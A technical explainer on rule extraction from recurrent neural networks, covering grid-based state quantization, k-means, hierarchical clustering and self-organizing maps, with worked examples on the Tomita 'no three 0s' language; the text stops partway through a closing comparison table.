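# Extracting finite automata from recurrent networks by quantizing and clustering hidden states

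## What is extracted, and what does the network hold in its hidden state?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of real numbers, its hidden state, from each item to the next. This vector holds everything the network retains about the items it has already read. A finite automaton also reads a sequence one item at a time, but its only memory is which of finitely many states it is in, and a table gives the next state for each state and input symbol. Since about 1990, researchers have been turning trained recurrent networks into finite automata that give the same answers, or nearly the same. They divide the space of hidden states into finitely many regions, or cells, treat each cell as one state of an automaton, and fill in the table by recording which cell the network moves to on each symbol. This is usually called rule extraction, because the table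 amounts to a set of rules.

A person can draw a small automaton on paper and follow it by hand to get an exact answer for a string of any length, but nobody can read a matrix of trained weights that way. Extracting an automaton is difficult because the space of hidden states isn't already divided into regions, and the automaton's size and correctness depend on where one puts the boundaries.

### Strings, regular languages and automata

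An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, in most of this research just 0 and 1. A string is a finite, possibly empty, sequence of symbols, and a language is any set of strings. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) defines a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) by an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and symbol. The DFA accepts a string if reading it from the start state ends in an accepting state. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it. Many simple languages are not regular. The standard example is balanced brackets, because recognizing them requires counting open brackets without an upper limit, which a finite set of states cannot do.

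The running example from here on is the language of all strings over 0 and 1 that never contain three 0s in a row. Its DFA needs to track only how many 0s the string currently ends in, and whether the forbidden run has already occurred:

| State | What has happened so far | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | no 0 at the end | B | A | yes |
| B | one 0 at the end | C | A | yes |
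| C | two 0s at the end | D | A | yes |
| D | 000 has occurred | D | D | no |

On the string 10010, the automaton starts in A, moves through A, B, C, A and B, and accepts. On 100010, it reaches D at the fourth symbol and stays there. The automaton needs at least four states because the number of consecutive 0s that leads to rejection is different from each one, with three from A, two from B, one from C and none from D.

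State D is a dead state, meaning no continuation leads out of it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, call it a "garbage state" and point out that a network can learn it only if the training data include rejected strings. Even then, networks can fail to learn it. Pollack (1991), in *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers*, trained a network on examples of the language of strings containing only 1s, and the trained network accepted strings with a 0 if enough 1s came after it.

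"No three 0s in a row" is the fourth of seven small languages that Masaru Tomita published in 1982, each with a short list of strings to accept and reject. They are called the Tomita grammars and became the standard test for this work. A regular grammar is a set of rules that generates a regular language, and each DFA corresponds to one. The last column below shows how many of the 2047 strings of length ten or less belong to each language, as counted by Watrous and Kuhn in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*.

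| No. | Strings in the language | States in the smallest DFA | Accepted, of 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | no odd-length run of 0s anywhere after an odd-length run of 1s | 5 | 652 |
| 4 | no 000 | 4 | 1103 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | 683 |
| 6 | number of 1s minus number of 0s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | 683 |
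| 7 | a run of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of which may be empty | 5 | 561 |

Papers describe these languages slightly differently, and the difference matters for the third. Wang and colleagues define it as the strings in which an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s. Read literally, this definition admits 11011100110, which Tomita listed among the strings to reject.

Tomita's lists are also very short. They include nine of the eleven strings up to length ten in language 1, but only ten of the 1103 in language 4, so a network can fit every example and still learn a different language. Watrous and Kuhn trained one network on language 3 until its error was almost zero, but it then classified only 78% of the strings up to length ten correctly. An extracted automaton therefore has to be measured both for agreement (how often it classifies strings as the network does) and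 for accuracy (how often it classifies them correctly for the target language).

### The second-order network

Most of the early extraction work used a second-order network, a recurrent network whose weights multiply products of a hidden unit and an input unit. Write S_i(t) for the value of hidden unit i after t symbols and I_k(t) for the value of input unit k. The update is

$$S_i(t+1) = g\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, S_j(t)\, I_k(t)\Big), \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

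The function g is the sigmoid, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. With N hidden units, every hidden state is therefore a point in an N-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.

The input is one-hot, with one input unit per symbol. At each step the current symbol's unit is 1 and all the others are 0, so the terms for other symbols drop out of the sum. If the current symbol is k, the network multiplies the hidden vector by the N-by-N matrix of weights W_ijk for that k, then applies the sigmoid. A network over 0 and 1 is therefore a pair of functions from the cube to itself, one applied on reading 0 and the other on reading 1, much as a DFA's table has one column of next states for 0 and another for 1.

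The resemblance is close enough that one can write an automaton directly into the weights, as Giles, Miller and colleagues point out in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*. For the running example, we can use one hidden unit for each of the states A to D and set W_ijk to +10 if symbol k takes state j to state i, and to −10 otherwise. If the hidden state is close to (1, 0, 0, 0), which stands for A, and the network reads a 0, unit B receives a total input of about +10 and the other three about −10. Since g(10) is roughly 0.99995 and g(−10) roughly 0.00005, the new hidden state is close to (0, 1, 0, 0), which stands for B. The sigmoid pushes each value back toward 0 or 1 at every step, so small errors do not build up.

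A first-order network, the more familiar kind, multiplies its hidden state by the same weight matrix whatever the symbol is, and the symbol only adds a fixed amount to each unit's input. Giles and colleagues report that in preliminary runs they could extract the same automata from first-order networks, but the networks converged less often and more slowly. The extraction procedure does not depend on the second-order form.

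One hidden unit, the response unit, gives the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between this unit's value after the last symbol of a string and a target, which is 1 if the string is in the language and 0 otherwise. Omlin and Giles then read a value above 0.5 as "accept" and anything else as "reject". Every prefix of a string is itself a string, so this rule also labels the hidden states reached partway through an input. These labels determine which states of the extracted automaton are accepting.

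### Why anyone expected to find states

Training does not push a network toward using one unit per state, but the network does have to distinguish some strings. In the running example, a network that answers correctly on all strings must have different hidden states after 1 and after 10, because adding 00 gives 100, which is in the language, and 1000, which is not. It need not have the same hidden state after 1 and after 11, although the DFA is in state A both times. The hope behind extraction is that strings reaching the same DFA state still lead to nearby hidden states.

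Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a first-order network with only three hidden units to predict the next letter of strings from a small grammar over five letters. Each letter occurs at two places in the grammar with different successors, so the current letter alone is not enough to predict the next one. After 60,000 training strings, they tested the network on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical. It accepted all the grammatical strings and rejected all the others. They then clustered the hidden vectors by similarity. The clusters matched the nodes of the grammar, with vectors used to predict the successors of the same node grouped together, whatever letter the network had just read.

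Within each group, the vectors divided further according to the path the string had taken to reach the node. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988), an earlier report from the same research group, had already described hidden vectors as encoding information about the entire path. A DFA does not record the path, and this information was of no use in the original task. It became useful when Cleeremans and colleagues limited strings to eight letters and trained a network with 15 hidden units on 21 of the 43 legal strings. That network correctly predicted two possible next letters after TSSXXV but only one after TSSSXXV, which is one letter longer. The limited language is still regular, but its automaton needs more states because it has to keep track of length. Whether a small difference between two hidden vectors marks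 a difference of state therefore depends on the language and cannot be determined from the vectors alone.

However, the groups matched the nodes only when hidden units were scarce. Networks with more units than the task needed could pass the same acceptance tests without forming clear groups for the nodes, so a perfect recognizer's hidden states need not resemble those of the smallest automaton.

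Later studies looked at second-order networks. Omlin and Giles trained one with four hidden units on the "no 000" language and found clumps when they plotted its hidden states two units at a time. They took collections of these clumps to be the states of the learned automaton, and said the clumps tend to be better separated in networks that do well on unseen strings. Pollack plotted the hidden states of one network for each Tomita language. The plots for languages 1 and 4 showed the clumps he expected, while those for languages 3, 6 and 7 showed intricate sets that seemed to have infinitely many distinct points. None of his networks had learned the intended minimal automaton, so the plots are weak evidence about successful networks, but they do show that hidden states do not always form clumps. Blair and Pollack (1997), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, add that fitting the training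 data with a non-regular language may be simpler for a small network. No finite automaton matches such a network exactly, so extraction can give at best an approximation.

### The method in outline

Groups of vectors are not yet an automaton. Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, notes that a cluster analysis shows which hidden states lie close together and leaves out how the network moves from one group to another. The early studies could name their clusters only because the experimenters already had the grammar and could borrow its labels. Without it, one has to record the transitions. Nearly all the methods have the same four steps:

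1. Run the trained network on many strings and collect the hidden states.
2. Partition the space of hidden states into cells.
3. Connect the cells: if a hidden state in one cell moves to another cell on reading a symbol, add that transition to the table.
4. Minimize the resulting DFA, that is, merge states that no continuation of the input can tell apart.

The order is not strict. The grid methods of the 1990s fix the cells in advance and discover hidden states as they go along.

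People extracted automata from networks for two reasons. One was to see what a network had learned, which matters when somebody must check a model before using it. Wang and colleagues give credit scoring and medical diagnosis as examples. The other was to infer an unknown grammar from examples by training a network on them and then extracting an automaton from it. Giles and colleagues had a program generate a random ten-state automaton, did not look at it, and trained networks on 1000 strings labelled by it. The DFA they picked from those they extracted was the correct one. It made no errors on strings up to length 15, while the networks still made some, usually on less than 1% of the strings. The method therefore succeeded at inferring the grammar, but the DFA makes the network look slightly more accurate than it is because it leaves out the network's mistakes.

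Running the string 10010 through a network trained on the "no 000" language gives six hidden states, v0 before any input and v1 to v5 after the successive symbols. Suppose the partition puts v0, v1 and v4 in cell A, v2 and v5 in cell B, and v3 in cell C. The transitions are then A to A on 1, A to B on 0, B to C on 0 and C to A on 1, and the last step, from v4 to v5, confirms A to B on 0. The extracted automaton still lacks the transition from B on 1 and the rejecting state D, which only strings containing 000 reach.

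Now suppose the cells are larger, and v2 and v3, the hidden states after 10 and after 100, share one. Reading another 0 takes v2 to v3, which is in the same cell, but takes v3 to the hidden state after 1000, which the response unit should label "reject". The cell then has two different destinations on the same symbol. This is a transition conflict, which no DFA can contain. If the cells are smaller instead, and v0, v1 and v4 each have their own, the automaton may have three copies of state A, but it can still give the right answers. Minimization can merge these copies, but it cannot separate v2 from v3 once they share a cell, because it only merges states.

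## How did the 1990s methods cut the state space into a grid?

A grid method divides the state space into cells that do not depend on which hidden states the network produces. Each hidden unit of a second-order network takes values between 0 and 1, and the method cuts this range into q equal intervals, where q is called the quantization level. With N hidden units, the cuts divide the cube of possible hidden states into q^N boxes of equal size, and each box is a cell. At q = 2 the only cut is at 0.5, so a cell is a list of which units are on and which are off. At q = 3 the cuts are at 1/3 and 2/3, so each unit is low, middle or high.

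Giles and colleagues named this procedure "dynamic state partitioning" in their 1991 paper on unknown grammars, and applied it to networks both during and after training. It also appears in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992), and Omlin and Giles (1996) describe it in more detail.

### The search

Most of the grid's cells can't be reached by any string, so the algorithm runs the network and records only the cells it enters. The cell containing the initial hidden state becomes the automaton's start state. From there, the algorithm applies each symbol of the alphabet. Each new cell the network enters becomes a new state, and the search later continues from it. If the network lands in a cell already found, the algorithm records the transition and goes no further along that path. If it lands in the cell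 it came from, the transition is a loop.

The search is breadth-first, so it processes all the cells one symbol away from the start before those two symbols away, and so on. In the pseudocode below, F_k is the function the network applies to its hidden state when it reads symbol k.

```
cell(h):  for each unit value x in h, the interval number min(floor(q*x), q-1)

start = cell(h0)                     # h0 is the initial hidden state
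rep[start] = h0
queue = [start]

while queue is not empty:
    c = take the first cell from queue
    accepting[c] = (response unit of rep[c] > 0.5)
    for each symbol k, in a fixed order:
        h = F_k(rep[c])
        d = cell(h)
        if d has no representative:  # a new cell
            rep[d] = h
            add d to the end of queue
        next[c, k] = d               # recorded in every case

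minimize the automaton (start, next, accepting)
```

Many hidden states may fall into the same cell. The algorithm keeps only the first one it reaches, the cell's representative (`rep` in the pseudocode), and computes all the cell's outgoing transitions from it. The representative is always a hidden state that the network reaches on some string. Because the search is breadth-first, no shorter string leads to the cell in the extracted automaton. Later methods often find transitions in other ways, such as collecting them from many vectors per cell.

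Running the finished automaton is therefore the same as running the network and, after every symbol, replacing its hidden state with the representative of the cell it landed in. This replacement can help with long strings, which Giles and colleagues suggest networks misclassify because small errors accumulate from symbol to symbol. Each replacement removes the accumulated error. Replacement does harm when the representative and the hidden state it replaces would lead to different answers later in the string.

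The procedure always ends because there are finitely many cells and each enters the queue at most once. It always produces a DFA with a complete transition table because each cell has a single representative vector and the algorithm tries every symbol on it. Transition conflicts cannot appear because the algorithm never tries symbols on a second vector from the same cell. This is true of any network, including an untrained one or one whose language isn't regular, so extracting an automaton this way is no evidence that the network has learned one.

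### The search on the "no 000" language

Omlin and Giles illustrate the algorithm with two hidden units, q = 3 and the language of strings without 000. The grid has nine cells, and the search reaches six. In their description, the start cell loops on 0 and leads to a second cell on 1. This automaton would still be in its start state after reading 000 and would accept the string, so the two symbols seem to be swapped in print. With the symbols exchanged, the start cell loops on 1 and the first 0 leads out of it, as in the four-state automaton with states A to D. Four states are enough for this language, so a correct six-state automaton must contain duplicate states, which minimization merges.

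A network with hand-picked weights makes it possible to follow a whole search in numbers. Take two hidden units, S₁ and S₂, where S₁ is also the response unit, and let g be the sigmoid as before. On reading 0, the network computes

$$S_1' = g(3S_1 - 5S_2), \qquad S_2' = g(-0.5\,S_1 + 5S_2),$$

and on reading 1 it computes

$$S_1' = g(20S_1 - 10S_2), \qquad S_2' = g(-20S_1 + 10S_2).$$

The initial hidden state is (1, 0). With these weights, a 1 resets the network almost exactly to (1, 0) unless 000 has already occurred, and each 0 moves it one step further away. The network classifies every string correctly, whatever its length. The search at q = 3 goes as follows:

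| Cell (S₁, S₂) | Representative | First reached by | On 0 | On 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: high, low | (1, 0) | empty string | (0.953, 0.378), new cell 2 | (1.000, 0.000), cell 1 |
| 2: high, middle | (0.953, 0.378) | 0 | (0.725, 0.804), new cell 3 | (1.000, 0.000), cell 1 |
| 3: high, high | (0.725, 0.804) | 00 | (0.137, 0.975), new cell 4 | (0.998, 0.002), cell 1 |
| 4: low, high | (0.137, 0.975) | 000 | (0.011, 0.992), cell 4 | (0.001, 0.999), cell 4 |

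After eight updates the queue is empty, and the other five cells of the grid have not been reached. The response unit is above 0.5 in the representatives of cells 1 to 3 and below it in that of cell 4, so cells 1 to 3 are accepting. Cells 1 to 4 correspond one-to-one to the states A to D, so the automaton needs no minimization.

Several different vectors fall in cell 4. Its representative is (0.137, 0.975), but any further symbol takes the network to a point much closer to (0, 1). At q = 10, a cut at 0.1 separates the representative from these later points, and the same search finds five cells. Two of them are rejecting cells from which no string leads to an accepting cell, so minimization merges them. Because of duplicates like these, a search can find more cells than the language needs states.

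### What the grid costs

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of hidden units, since each additional unit multiplies it by q:

| Hidden units N | Quantization level q | Cells q^N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 256 |
| 8 | 10 | 100,000,000 |
| 50 | 2 | about 10^15 |
| 100 | 2 | about 10^30 |

These numbers are only upper bounds on the work, because the algorithm never builds the grid. It stores one vector for each cell it has reached and updates the network once per symbol for each vector. If it reaches R cells and the alphabet has m symbols, it needs R × m updates, whatever the size of q^N. For 256 cells and two symbols, this is at most 512 updates, which was easily feasible in 1991.

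Giles and colleagues report that the network usually enters far fewer than q^N cells. They tracked a network with four hidden units while it learned the "no 000" language. At q = 4 its grid has 256 cells, but the extracted automata never had more than about 35 states, even before minimization. If a small network like this stores what it has learned in clumps of hidden states, a new symbol mostly takes it to a clump it has visited before, and the search soon runs out of new cells. The sigmoid also keeps the number of visited cells down, because it leaves the middle of the cube fairly empty.

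Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that this doesn't carry over to modern networks, which can have hundreds or thousands of hidden values. Omlin and Giles demonstrated the technique on networks with 8. Weiss and colleagues also tested it on gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks in which learned gates control how much of the hidden state each symbol overwrites. Some of these networks had learned the Tomita languages and others random languages over three letters whose smallest DFA has ten states. Weiss and colleagues ran the grid search at q = 2 and stopped it after 1000 seconds to limit its use of memory.

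The search did not finish in that time. The incomplete automata often had more than 60,000 states, although the languages needed at most ten. They also failed on almost every string of length 1000, because they reached a transition that the search had not yet filled in. On the strings that an automaton could process to the end, it often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. Weiss and colleagues suggest that the grid may be fine enough to describe the network well, or that it may have so many cells (2^50 for their smallest networks) that practically every hidden state the search reached had its own cell.

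In the second case the search would hardly ever return to a known cell, so it would list strings in order of length. A three-letter alphabet has 88,573 strings of up to ten letters, so a list of 60,000 states would end partway through the strings of length ten. An automaton like this is a lookup table for short strings. It would agree with the network almost perfectly on those and give no output for long ones. Weiss and colleagues observed this pattern, although that doesn't prove that this is what happened.

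The result from Weiss and colleagues is more damaging to the grid method because they used q = 2, the coarsest grid that separates any hidden states. Since q = 1 puts all hidden states into one cell, a network with 50 hidden units has either one cell or at least 10^15, and a researcher whose search does not finish cannot switch to a coarser grid. However, their networks had at least 50 hidden units for languages that need no more than ten states, and smaller networks trained on the same languages might have left the search fewer cells to visit. Weiss and colleagues were also comparing the grid with their own method, which extracted small, accurate automata from the same networks within 30 seconds. The word "quantization" is still used for methods without a grid, and *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (Dave, Kifer and colleagues,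 2024) applies it to extraction by two clustering techniques, k-means and self-organizing maps.

### Boundaries in the wrong place

Even when the search takes little compute, the grid may put hidden states that need separating into the same cell, because its cuts are fixed in advance and depend only on q.

The two-unit network above shows how this can go wrong. At q = 2, the only cut on each unit is at 0.5. The initial state (1, 0) and the state after one 0, (0.953, 0.378), both have S₁ above the cut and S₂ below it, so they share a cell. The search starts from (1, 0), finds that both 0 and 1 lead back to the same cell, and stops. The resulting automaton has a single accepting state, so it accepts every string, including 000. The network classifies every string correctly, so the error comes entirely from the position of the cut.

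The search succeeds narrowly at q = 3. The value 0.378 is only about 0.04 above the cut at 1/3, and the value 0.725 in the representative of cell 3 is only about 0.06 above the cut at 2/3. Someone who had already seen the four groups of hidden states could have separated them much more safely with one cut at 0.5 on S₁ and two cuts at 0.2 and 0.6 on S₂, which would also take only six cells instead of nine. Watrous and Kuhn's extraction method goes partway toward this by giving each unit its own intervals and adjusting them during extraction to merge or split states.

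The network accepts if its response unit is above 0.5. With equal intervals, 0.5 is a boundary of the grid only if q is even. If q is odd, 0.5 lies in the middle of an interval, so a single cell can contain both hidden states that the network accepts and others that it rejects. The whole cell then gets the label of its representative.

The opposite error, cutting through the middle of a clump, is less serious. It slows the search by producing duplicates of one state, as with the two rejecting cells at q = 10. However, the grid also splits the values of units that have no influence on the network's answers. If such a unit varies from string to string, the search has to explore many cells that differ only in that unit's value. Several experiments have examined how the automaton's size and accuracy change as q increases.

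### The order of the symbols

Because the representative is the first vector to arrive, the extracted DFA can also depend on which symbol the search tries first. Giles and colleagues note this, as do Omlin and Giles. The order can matter only if a cell contains hidden states that lead to different answers later, because otherwise any of them would work equally well as the representative.

Adding a third hidden unit to the two-unit network produces an example. The new unit is 1 at the start and falls to almost 0 after the network reads a symbol. Weights of −10 from S₁ and S₂ to the new unit, on both symbols, achieve this. The third unit does not affect the other two, so the network still classifies every string correctly. The initial hidden state is now (1, 0, 1). From there, the network moves to (0.953, 0.378, 0) after a 0 and to (1, 0, 0) after a 1. At q = 2, the states after a 0 and after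 a 1 share a cell, and the initial state is in a different one.

If the search tries 0 first, the representative of the shared cell is (0.953, 0.378, 0), the state after a single 0. A second 0 leads to a new accepting cell, and a third leads to the rejecting cell. The extracted automaton has four states, as many as the correct one, but it rejects every string that has two 0s in a row after its first symbol, including 100, which is in the language. If the search tries 1 first, the representative is (1, 0, 0), and both symbols lead back to the same cell. The search ends after two cells with an automaton that accepts everything. At q = 3 the two states no longer share a cell, and both orders give the correct automaton after minimization.

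Giles and colleagues used this dependence in their procedure for guessing an unknown grammar. They suggest repeating the extraction with different branching orders, values of q, numbers of units and initial conditions, then choosing a small automaton that comes up often. If two orders give different automata, some cell mixes hidden states that behave differently. Agreement between orders is much weaker evidence, because the original two-unit network at q = 2 gives the automaton that accepts everything whichever order is used.

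## How do clustering methods find states in the recorded hidden vectors?

A clustering method runs the network, records its hidden states, and then places its cells where these vectors lie. Suppose one hidden unit took the values 0.05, 0.08, 0.45, 0.52, 0.93 and 0.95 in six recorded hidden states, and that the first two values belong to one state of the automaton, the middle two to another, and the last two to a third. A grid with q = 2 splits the values at 0.5, so it puts 0.45 in the same cell as 0.05 and 0.08, and 0.52 in the same cell as 0.93 and 0.95. The clustering method k-means, with the number of clusters K set to 3, finds the three pairs.

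A grid with q = 3 would also separate them, because 1/3 and 2/3 happen to fall in the gaps. If the middle pair were 0.30 and 0.37 instead, the cut at 1/3 would split it, while k-means would still put both values in one cluster.

### K-means

K-means looks for the division of the recorded vectors into K clusters that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{h \in C_k} \lVert h - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

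Here C_k is the set of vectors in cluster k, and μ_k, the cluster's centre, is their mean. J is therefore the total squared distance of the vectors from the centres of their own clusters. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Choose K starting centres, or seeds, for example K of the recorded vectors at random.
2. Assign every vector to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it.
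4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes cluster.

Neither step can increase J. Step 2 assigns each vector to its nearest centre, and the mean of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. Since there are only finitely many ways to divide the vectors, the algorithm must stop. In the one-unit example, the centres end up at 0.065, 0.485 and 0.94, and the boundaries between cells lie halfway between them, at 0.275 and about 0.71. Every point of the state space has a nearest centre, so unrecorded hidden states also belong to a cell.

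The algorithm may stop at a poor division, depending on the seeds. Starting from 0.05, 0.45 and 0.95, it finds the three pairs, with J = 0.0031. Starting from 0.05, 0.08 and 0.45, it puts the four larger values in one cluster, whose centre moves to 0.7125. The value 0.45 is still closer to this centre than to 0.08, so the algorithm stops there. J is then 0.21, about 68 times as large, and two of the three centres are on values from the same state. The usual remedy is to run k-means from several sets of seeds and keep the result with the lowest J.

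The division with the lowest J can still be wrong, because every recorded vector counts equally and some states produce far more vectors than others. If 0.05 and 0.08 each occurred 500 times in the record and the other four values once, the poor division would have the lower J, since splitting the crowded pair would lower J by more than merging the two sparse pairs would raise it. Records can easily be this uneven. For the language of strings containing only 1s, the automaton is in the dead state after about 14 of the 15 symbols in a random string, on average.

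The scale of the units also affects the clusters. Suppose one unit is 0.1 or 0.9 depending on the last symbol, and another is 0.4 or 0.6 depending on whether 000 has occurred. A difference in the first unit adds 0.64 to the squared distance between two vectors, while a difference in the second adds only 0.04. With K = 2, k-means separates the vectors by last symbol and mixes those that the network should accept with those it should reject. Rescaling all units to the same spread gives the second unit equal weight, but it also magnifies units whose small variations mean nothing. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, left networks with rectified linear units out of his extraction experiments because clustering is sensitive to the lack of an upper limit on these units, which sigmoid units do have.

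### Twenty clusters for a handful of states

In 1993 Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, replaced the grid used by Giles and colleagues with k-means. They trained second-order networks with four or five hidden units on Tomita's languages 1, 4, 5 and 7 and on a vending machine that accepts a sequence of coins once the total is high enough. The target automata had two to seven states. Each training set had 100 to 300 random strings, with a maximum length between 10 and 20, and training took fewer than 500 passes through the set.

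Zeng and colleagues recorded the hidden state after every symbol of every training string and plotted these vectors at different stages of training. For the "no 000" language, they used 100 strings of up to 15 symbols. The vectors gradually gathered into separate groups, and when training succeeded after 52 passes, the hidden state jumped from group to group as the network read a string. The researchers report the same behaviour in all their experiments.

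They then ran k-means on the recorded vectors from random seeds and treated each cluster as a state, with its centre as the representative. To find a transition, they applied the network to the centre and found the centre nearest to the result. A centre is an average, so it may not be a hidden state that any string produces, unlike the representative of a grid cell. After minimization, the extracted automata were equivalent to the smallest automata for the target languages.

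Zeng and colleagues found the results more reliable when K was large, for example 20, although they give no failure rates for smaller values. One possible explanation is the random choice of seeds. Suppose the recorded vectors form four groups of equal size. Four random seeds land in four different groups only about 9% of the time, and k-means may not recover from a bad start. With twenty random seeds, some group is left without a seed about 1% of the time. The extra centres split groups into duplicate states, which minimization can merge.

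The groups of hidden vectors were stable only on strings not much longer than the training strings, and in 14 of 15 networks they blurred together on longer ones. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained a network in which each unit feeds back one of only two values, so its states don't need to be clustered. Das and Mozer, in *Finite State Machine Induction*, made clustering part of the training.

### Hierarchical clustering

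Hierarchical clustering doesn't need seeds or a value of K at the start. It begins with every recorded vector as its own cluster, merges the two closest clusters, and repeats the merging until one cluster remains. The merges form a tree, and the height of each merge is the distance between the two clusters it joined.

A linkage rule defines the distance between clusters that contain several vectors. Single linkage takes the distance between their two closest members, complete linkage the distance between their two farthest members, and average linkage the mean over all pairs. For the six values of the one-unit example, the three rules merge in the same order but at different heights:

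| Merge | Single | Complete | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 with 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 with 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.45 with 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| low pair with middle pair | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| these four with high pair | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.665 |

To get states from the tree, one cuts it at some height, keeping the merges below that height and undoing the rest. A cut anywhere between 0.07 and 0.37 gives the three pairs under every rule. A cut at 0.05 gives four states, and a cut at 0.4 gives two or three, depending on the rule. The height of the cut sets the number of states, much as K does in k-means, but one can look at the tree before choosing the height.

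Trained networks don't always leave such a clear gap. The hidden vectors that Cleeremans and colleagues clustered formed groups within groups, so the height of the cut determines which groups count as states. Sometimes no single height works. If one state's vectors lie in two clumps 0.3 apart while two different states lie only 0.2 apart, any cut that keeps the clumps together also merges the two states. Cutting low is safer, because minimization can merge the duplicate states afterward.

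The linkage rule matters most when groups are long or irregular. Single linkage can keep a long, curved group in one cluster, but a few stray vectors between two groups are enough to join them. Complete linkage is less affected by stray vectors but tends to split long groups.

### Letting the training strings stop the merging

Alquézar and Sanfeliu (1994), in *A hybrid connectionist-symbolic approach to regular grammatical inference based on neural learning*, objected that existing clustering methods require the user to choose a parameter such as K arbitrarily, and that the resulting automaton may still misclassify the training strings. Their method also merges the closest clusters step by step, but it uses the training strings to decide when to stop.

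Jacobsson describes a procedure that starts from a prefix tree, which has one node for every prefix of a training string and an edge for every symbol that extends one prefix to another. Each node has the hidden vector that the network reaches on that prefix and a label, which is accept or reject if the prefix is itself a training string and unknown otherwise. The algorithm treats the nodes as the states of an initial automaton and repeatedly merges the two states whose vectors are closest, until the next merge would contradict the training strings.

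The two-unit network from the grid search can show how this works. Suppose the training strings are 1, 00 and 001, which belong to the "no 000" language, and 000, which doesn't. The prefix tree has six nodes:

| Prefix | Hidden vector | Label |
|---|---|---|
| empty string | (1, 0) | unknown |
| 0 | (0.953, 0.378) | unknown |
| 1 | (1.000, 0.000) | accept |
| 00 | (0.725, 0.804) | accept |
| 000 | (0.137, 0.975) | reject |
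| 001 | (0.998, 0.002) | accept |

The vectors for the empty string, 1 and 001 are almost identical, so these nodes merge first. The next closest is the node for 0, at a distance of about 0.38. If it joined them, the merged state would have two destinations on reading 0, because the empty string leads to 0, which is inside the merged state, and 0 leads to 00, which is outside. To remove this transition conflict, 00 would have to join as well, and then 000 for the same reason. The state would then contain both 1, which the automaton must accept, and 000, which it must reject. Merging therefore stops with four states, which are the states A to D of the correct automaton. Three transitions are missing, from B on 1 and from D on both symbols, because no training string uses them.

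Alquézar and Sanfeliu can thus guarantee a consistent DFA, meaning one that classifies every training string correctly, and the user chooses only how to measure the distance between clusters. They claim the smallest size only among the consistent automata that hierarchical clustering can produce, so a different order of merging might lead to a smaller one. The guarantee covers the training labels, not the network's answers, so the automaton will disagree with the network on any training string the network misclassifies. This makes the method better suited to inferring a language from examples than to describing a network's mistakes. A later study by the same researchers and colleagues covered at least 15 regular languages and two types of network, and according to Jacobsson the extracted automata did significantly better on average than the networks.

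### Self-organizing maps

K-means can get stuck because a centre moves only in response to the vectors in its own cluster. A self-organizing map, a method developed by Teuvo Kohonen, has nodes that pull their neighbours along. Each node j has a position w_j in the state space, and fixed links determine which nodes are neighbours. The algorithm takes the recorded vectors one at a time. For each vector h it finds the closest node, c, and updates every node's position:

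$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \eta\,\lambda(j,c)\,(h - w_j)$$

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets the step size. The factor λ(j, c) is 1 for the closest node, smaller for its neighbours and 0 for nodes far away along the links. Both η and the reach of λ shrink during training, so the map settles. Each node then becomes a state, and its cell contains all points closer to it than to any other node.

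The poor k-means result in the one-unit example had its centres at 0.05, 0.08 and 0.7125. Suppose these are three nodes linked in a line, with η at 0.5 and λ at 0.5 for direct neighbours. When the vector 0.95 arrives, the third node is closest and moves to about 0.83. The second node, as its neighbour, moves from 0.08 to about 0.30 and becomes the closest to 0.45 and 0.52. After this single update, each of the three pairs has its own node. If λ were 0 for all neighbours, only the closest node would move, and the map would amount to k-means run one vector at a time.

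Tiňo and Šajda used such a map in 1995 to extract automata from second-order networks. Jacobsson reports that their map had a star topology, in which several arms of linked nodes extend from a central node. The line of three nodes above is the simplest case, with a centre and two arms. A star plausibly suits hidden states that form separate groups, because each arm can extend toward a different group, whereas a flat sheet has to place some nodes in the empty space between groups.

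Tiňo and a co-author recorded the hidden states on the training strings, which came from languages with two or three input symbols. Their networks produced two or three output symbols, and Jacobsson credits them as the first to extract automata that do more than accept or reject. Vectors from one cell can lead to different cells, so they needed an extra step to remove conflicting transitions, and this step could fail. Tiňo and a different co-author later replaced the self-organizing map with a dynamic cell structure, which learns the links between its nodes during training.

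### Choices, costs and the network's steps

The methods ask the user for different things, and their costs grow differently with the number n of recorded vectors and the number N of hidden units:

| Method | What the user chooses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grid search | q, order of symbols | one network update per symbol for each cell reached, with up to q^N cells |
| K-means | K, seeds, scaling of units | about n × K × N multiplications per round |
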